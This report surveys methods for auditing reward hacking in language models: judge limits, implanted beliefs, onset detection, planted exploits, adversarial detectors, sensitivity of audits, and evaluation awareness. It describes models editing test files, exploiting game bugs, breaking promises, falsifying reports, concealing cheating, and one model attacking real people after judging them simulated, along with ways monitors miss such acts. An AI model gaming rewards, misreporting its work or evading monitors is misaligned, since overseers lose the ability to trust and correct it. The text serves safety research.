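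Their main theorem shows that when a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, ρ² can't exceed one half, so no unbiased method of this kind can reduce the number of trusted labels needed by more than half. A judge can also rank a better model below a worse one. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. One model gets the same 80 right plus 5 more, and another gets the 80 right plus 10 more. If the judge treats its own answers as correct, it gives the first model 95 points and the second only 90, because it marks every correction of its own mistakes as an error.

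Dorner and colleagues show that a judge that agrees with trusted labels 85 percent of the time can still overrate one model and underrate another, each by 15 percentage points. It could therefore reverse the order of two models whose true scores differ by almost 30 points. In their experiments on exam questions and conversations, using a judge rarely cut the number of trusted labels needed by more than half, and did so only when the best models of the time judged much weaker ones. An auditor whose judge is no more accurate than the agent should therefore plan to collect at least half as many trusted labels as they would need without a judge.

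## Audits of reward hacking in trained language models

Trusted labels expose reward hacking only if someone can recognize a bad outcome. If auditors can run or retrain the model, they can also change the conditions so that an honest model and a hacking one would behave differently, or plant an exploit and record whether the model uses it. Auditors then don't have to infer misconduct from old logs, but each method depends on some other fact they already know.

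### Why pleasing the grader looks like serving the user

Suppose buyers want washing machines with low running costs, and graders reward purchasing assistants for recommending them. One assistant recommends these machines because buyers want them, and another because graders reward it. Both give every buyer the same advice and earn the same reward, so neither the logs nor further training can separate them. Their advice would differ only if buyers and graders preferred different machines, for example if graders began to favor machines with more features.

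*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls the second assistant's tendency reward-seeking, and measures it by how much a model's behavior changes with its beliefs about what the grader rewards. A reward-seeking model can behave well as long as the grader rewards good behavior. A model that doesn't represent a grader can still hack its reward through a fixed habit, such as skipping difficult tests.

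An auditor could simply tell the model in its prompt that graders and users disagree, but capable models may recognize this as a test. In one example, a model sided with the users because it expected graders to reward that choice. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed the model's beliefs through training:

1. They described a fictional world in which OpenAI's grader prefers one coding style and another party prefers the opposite. The other party was the users, OpenAI's leadership or, as a control, EU law.
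2. A language model expanded each description into thousands of documents, such as memos and news articles. The documents covered only what each party prefers, because a model could simply imitate any AI behavior they described.
3. The researchers trained one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped.
4. Both copies then did the same coding tasks.

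For a style f, such as building lists without explicit loops, the measure is

gap = (rate of f when the grader prefers f and the other party opposes it) − (rate of f when the other party prefers f and the grader opposes it)

A positive gap means that the model follows the grader's preference over the other party's. The two preferences must conflict. In an early version that taught only one party's preference, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that EU law required a certain style, inferred that the leadership would endorse the law, and adopted the style.

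To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, each to please a different party. On short programming tasks, the test identified the right party every time. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favored the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that version and to the original model's lean toward the grader. If they are right, a change in the gap is more informative than its size.

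### Which side o3 took

Højmark and colleagues applied the test to four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the model's preference for the grader over every other party grew during training, while its preferences among the other parties changed much less. The growth in preference for the grader was clear on some sets and uncertain on others.

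A second experiment replaced coding style with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and completing the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise and the patterns that different motives would produce.

| Model | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion |
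|---|---|---|
| Would serve the grader | Often | Rarely |
| Would serve the leadership | Rarely | Often |
| Would keep promises regardless | Rarely | Rarely |
| Early o3 checkpoint | 40% | 24% |
| Late o3 checkpoint | 87% | 9% |

For the late checkpoint, the odds of a broken promise were about 68 times as high in the first condition as in the second, compared with about twice as high for the early checkpoint. Each figure comes from about 300 runs, so chance can't explain the difference. The same pattern appeared in a task where the model could falsify regulatory reports.

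The experiment shows that the model became much more honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, even though it also believed that the leadership wanted the opposite. It doesn't show that learning about a dishonest grader made the model dishonest, because the late checkpoint was already breaking its promise at close to the 87 percent rate before it saw any documents.

The researchers also tested two models that Redwood Research, a safety organization, had trained on coding tasks. Both had learned to pass tests by editing the test files. On one style choice, the average gap in favor of the grader was 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version that hacked. For Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the larger gaps suggest that the models had learned a broader tendency to please graders from hacking.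 But the Kimi K2.5 result shows that a model can hack its reward routinely and still have a small gap.

### What instilled beliefs leave uncertain

This audit doesn't require judging how good an answer is, because the researchers chose the pair of preferences in the documents and use them as the ground truth. That makes it attractive for tasks without a right answer. For example, an auditor could teach two copies of a purchasing assistant opposite beliefs about what buyers and graders want, then compare their recommendations.

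The auditor can't be sure, however, that the model uses the belief. Højmark and colleagues found that models could often state an implanted preference when asked but fail to recall it during a complex task. A gap near zero could therefore mean that the model doesn't seek reward or that the training didn't work. The documents about one party may also be more convincing than those about the other, which could distort a single gap but is less likely to explain a change between checkpoints. Training on the documents could also change the model in ways unrelated to the belief.

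The evidence about o3 comes from one training run and mostly short coding tasks. A more capable model might detect the implanted belief and hide its reaction. The test would also miss a model that flatters buyers out of habit, because its flattery wouldn't depend on its beliefs about graders. A large gap is evidence about a model's tendencies, so it can't show whether a particular past recommendation was a hack.

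### Finding when hacking began

Developers who suspect a hack need to know when it began in order to choose an earlier checkpoint to return to. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, created training runs where they could determine this. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with the reward

proxy reward = score from an ordinary AI judge + 0.5 · b

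where b is 1 if a second judge finds a chosen feature in the answer and 0 otherwise. The features were particular words, blessing phrases, self-praise and a fixed format. The researchers tried each one on instruction-following tasks and on health questions.

Hacking appeared in six of the eight combinations. It tended to start earlier when the feature was more common in good answers than in bad ones at the beginning of training. Ordinary training would then reinforce the feature along with the quality. On HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, the original model scored 42.8, and training without a bonus raised this to 47.4. With a bonus for self-praise, the score fell to 36.1. With a bonus for particular words, it was 44.4, so that run counts as reward hacking if the reference policy is the model trained without a bonus, but not if it is the original model.

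The researchers dated the onset of hacking to the first training step at which the average bonus and the share of top-scoring answers with the feature had each passed its threshold. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the most common result. Onset therefore marks when the shortcut became common, which may not be when quality began to fall.

They then gave an auditing agent the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the separate bonus. The agent compared early and late checkpoints and formed a hypothesis about what had changed. It then measured how common the suspected feature was at steps in between, and searched more closely where the feature became more common. The table compares the agent's estimates with those of a fixed monitor, a language model that examined three answers at each of 16 steps and judged each step separately.

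| Rewarded feature and task | Reference onset | Auditing agent | Fixed monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-praise, instructions | 478 | 482 | 332 |
| Particular words, instructions | 116 | 132 | 169 |
| Format, instructions | 301 | 383 | 283 |
| Particular words, health | 91 | 86 | No alert |
| Blessing phrases, health | 68 | 75 | No alert |
| Self-praise, health | 460 | 454 | No alert |

The agent detected all six cases. Its largest error, for format, is smaller than it looks because the onset ranges from step 301 to step 443 depending on the threshold. The fixed monitor missed all three health runs. A polite closing line looks normal in any single answer and becomes suspicious only when it appears in more answers over time.

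In an earlier development run, which used a different language model, the agent correctly detected hacking but placed its onset at step 631 instead of 116. It had looked mainly at the first and last checkpoints and reported the last one, where the shortcut was most obvious. A developer who relied on that estimate and went back to step 600 would have kept a model that had been hacking for almost 500 steps.

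The comparison cannot show how often the search raises false alarms, because all six runs contained hacking. False alarms are a concern because the agent never saw a separate measure of quality. If a purchasing assistant began to mention running costs in every answer, the same search would find the change, even though it might be an improvement. Wang and colleagues could tell hacking from improvement because they had planted the bonus and kept the ordinary judge's score. Their method would still miss any bias the ordinary judge already had, and a search based on change would miss a shortcut that was common from the start.

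### Planting an exploit

In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) added a simulated file system to a collection of text games and planted four opportunities to cheat. In single-player games, the model could read a hidden solution or exploit a bug in the game's code. In two-player games, it could read the opponent's instructions or insert text into what the opponent saw. A program recorded every time the model used one of these opportunities, so the audit didn't need a human or AI to judge the model's answers.

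Each model played five runs of three consecutive games in each environment. The table shows the percentage of runs in which the model used the exploit at least once.

| Model | Hidden solution | Code bug | Read opponent's instructions | Alter opponent's input | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4 | 0 | 28 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 8.5 |
| gemma-4-31b-it | 0 | 36 | 0 | 0 | 9.0 |
| claude-sonnet-4.6 | 1.8 | 36 | 0 | 0 | 9.5 |
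| gpt-5.4-mini | 0 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 10.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 11 | 44 | 0 | 0 | 13.8 |
| o3 | 29.1 | 35 | 0 | 0 | 16.0 |
| kimi-k2.5 | 1.8 | 40 | 31.4 | 2.9 | 19.0 |
| gemini-3.1-pro | 7.2 | 8 | 34.3 | 31.4 | 20.2 |
| qwen3.6-plus | 12 | 50 | 28.6 | 0 | 22.7 |
| gpt-5-codex | 23.6 | 40 | 26.5 | 2.9 | 23.3 |
| glm-5.1 | 10 | 28 | 60.0 | 5.7 | 25.9 |
| grok-4.1-fast | 56.3 | 32 | 25.7 | 0 | 28.5 |

The overall average rate was 17.2 percent, but a model's rate for one exploit poorly predicted its rate for another. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest rate for code bugs and by far the highest for altering the opponent's input. If an auditor planted only one kind of exploit, the ranking of the models could depend heavily on which kind they chose.

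Small differences in the table mean little. gpt-5.4's 28 percent for code bugs is 7 out of 25 runs (five in each of five environments), with a 95 percent interval of about 14 to 48 percent. A zero in the two-player columns is typically 0 out of 35, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 8 percent.

In separate experiments with five of the models, hacking generally became more common as the games became harder. Explicitly forbidding hacking made it less common but didn't eliminate it. Three models played ten games of Wordle in a row with a memory of earlier games. They often took several games to discover the exploit, but after using it once they almost always used it again. An audit of single, easy games could therefore greatly underestimate hacking in long, difficult work.

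The audit identifies hacks from the record of what the model read, wrote or submitted. Opening the hidden solution file counts as a hack even if the model never uses the contents, so the rate may include some harmless cases. The audit would also miss every exploit that its designers didn't plant. For a purchasing assistant, they could plant a leaked list of the products that graders prefer and record whether the assistant opens it. This method wouldn't work for flattery, because no single action distinguishes flattery from ordinary politeness.

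### Training a detector against an attacker

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, search for exploits that nobody planted. They train an attacking language model to earn high scores from a fixed reward model, and a small classifier to detect when a high score is undeserved. The attacker also earns reward for fooling the classifier, so each keeps adapting to the other. The classifier takes as input the numbers that the reward model computes just before its final score, which contain more information than the score itself.

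To learn the difference, the detector needs examples of both kinds. The genuine examples are answers that people preferred in the original training data and that also passed a check against a ground-truth measure for the task. The exploitative ones are the attacker's answers with a high value of

suspicion = (1 − C) · G

G is the attacker's reward minus the preferred answer's reward, divided by the difference in reward between the preferred and rejected answers. C measures how closely the direction from the rejected answer to the attacker's answer matches the direction from the rejected answer to the preferred one, with 1 for exactly the same direction. If the rejected, preferred and attacker's answers score 1, 2 and 4, then G is 2. The suspicion is then 0.2 if C is 0.9, and rises to 1.6 if C is 0.2.

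The researchers compared 500 genuine answers with 500 exploitative ones that had similarly high rewards. The reward model gave the genuine answers an average score of 0.91 and the exploitative ones 0.89. The detector estimated the probability that each answer was genuine, averaging 0.89 for the genuine answers and 0.21 for the exploitative ones. GPT-4, which judged the answers by reading the text, separated the two groups less, with averages of 0.78 and 0.34.

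On programming tasks, where a model can cheat by tampering with the tests, the detector misjudged 5 to 6 percent of genuine answers and 5 to 6 percent of exploits. At those rates, if 1 percent of a model's answers were exploits, only about 15 percent of the answers the detector flagged would be exploits. In a less favorable result from the same paper, also on programming tasks, the detector rated a random genuine answer above a random exploit 84 percent of the time. The error rates above would imply at least 89 percent, so the two figures must come from different test sets.

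Beigi and colleagues also used the detector during training to reduce the reward for suspicious answers. Llama-3.1-8B's rate of cheating on programming tasks rose from about 4 percent to 57 percent after ordinary training, but only to 18 percent after training with the detector. A detector trained on flattery also worked fairly well on excessive length, and vice versa, ranking 75 to 77 percent of pairs correctly. Between either of those problems and cheating on code, detectors ranked only 55 to 62 percent of pairs correctly, not far above the 50 percent expected from guessing.

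This method searches for exploits automatically, but it still depends on reference labels. Held-out tests can supply these labels for programs, but purchasing advice has no equivalent. If raters were impressed by confident comparison tables, the preferred answers would contain such tables, and the detector would learn to treat them as genuine. The researchers acknowledge that the method can miss failures caused by flaws in the preference data. It also requires access to the reward model's internals, which outside auditors often lack.

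### What a low count means

In *Open Pareto-frontier 35B Intelligence for Co-work*, the Accio Team (2026) audited the training of Occamy-1.0, a model for long office tasks that involve files, code and business software. Automatic detectors first screened complete trajectories for signs of reward hacking, such as high reward after very little work. Reviewers then assessed each trajectory in context, and suspicious ones received an independent second review. Finally, the team checked the most serious cases against the raw record of the model's actions. It confirmed a hack only if it could causally link a specific action to manipulation of the evaluation.

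In the latest audit, the team confirmed four hacks in 4,352 trajectories, or 0.09 percent. This is the rate of confirmed hacking. To estimate the rate of actual hacking, an auditor also needs the sensitivity of the procedure, which is the share of real hacks it would confirm. The account of the audit gives no such figure. If all four confirmations are correct, then

expected number of hacks = 4 / sensitivity

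| Assumed sensitivity | Implied hacks | Share of trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4 | 0.09% |
| 50% | 8 | 0.18% |
| 10% | 40 | 0.9% |
| 1% | 400 | 9% |

Strict confirmation prevents false accusations but lowers sensitivity. If the first review, the second review and the final check each retained 80 percent of real hacks, the procedure would confirm only 51 percent of them. The second review can't catch a hack that the first one missed, because it covers only suspicious cases.

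All four confirmed hacks came from repeated attempts at the same task. The Accio Team takes this as a sign that hacking arose mainly from defects in tasks and graders rather than from strategic deception by the model. The team did find that agents could recover answers from grading files that appeared too early or from public copies of the source data, and that some tasks required tools that didn't work. But the four cases provide little evidence against deception, since a deceptive hack would probably be the hardest kind to link to a specific action. The procedure would also have trouble detecting an assistant that misleads buyers through wording alone, because the assistant's record of actions would look normal.

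An auditor can estimate sensitivity by adding known hacks to the trajectories without telling the reviewers. If the reviewers confirm 40 of 50 planted hacks, the sensitivity is about 80 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 67 to 89 percent. The estimate applies only to real hacks that are about as hard to spot as the planted ones.

In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, used an AI monitor to look for cheating in its cybersecurity tests. It also ran the monitor on examples that people had found, to estimate how many cases the monitor missed. Every model analysed tried to cheat at least some of the time. AISI treats its counts as lower bounds, and the examples people found may be easier than average to detect. Asking the models was not a reliable alternative, because they didn't consistently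 acknowledge their attempts and described them as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either.

### From tests to deployment

An audit that catches every hack in a test may still not show how often the model would hack in use, because the model may behave differently when it recognizes a test. Developers can also monitor a model while it is in use, but this may be getting harder. AISI's tests of models before release indicate that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, December 2026). The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the researchers had expected.

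If a model often suspected that it was being tested, an auditor would have little evidence about how it behaves when it doesn't. For example, if its written reasoning raised the possibility of a test in 95 percent of 1,000 test runs, only 50 runs would contain no mention of one. If the model behaved well in all 50, its rate of bad behavior in such runs could still be as high as about 6 percent. Those runs might also be unusual, and the model might have suspected a test in some of them without writing it down.

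A model can suspect a test without acting differently because of it. Audits by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, come closer to measuring whether the suspicion changes behavior. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that investigators examined the model's internal activity and an AI judge scored whether awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice. The judge found that it had in 43 percent of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how the choices changed. The awareness could have made the model more careful, or more willing to misbehave because nothing seemed real.

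An experiment could measure this effect by suppressing the model's internal representation of being tested and repeating the task. A related result suggests that this is feasible. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic found internal representations of graders in Claude Fable 5, and that suppressing them changed the model's behavior and lowered its training reward. The comparison would be fair only if the suppression didn't impair the model in other ways.

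A model can also mistake real use for a test. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity evaluations, Claude Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it stated that an attack would harm real people. The researchers therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behavior in a test as important evidence of misalignment even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.
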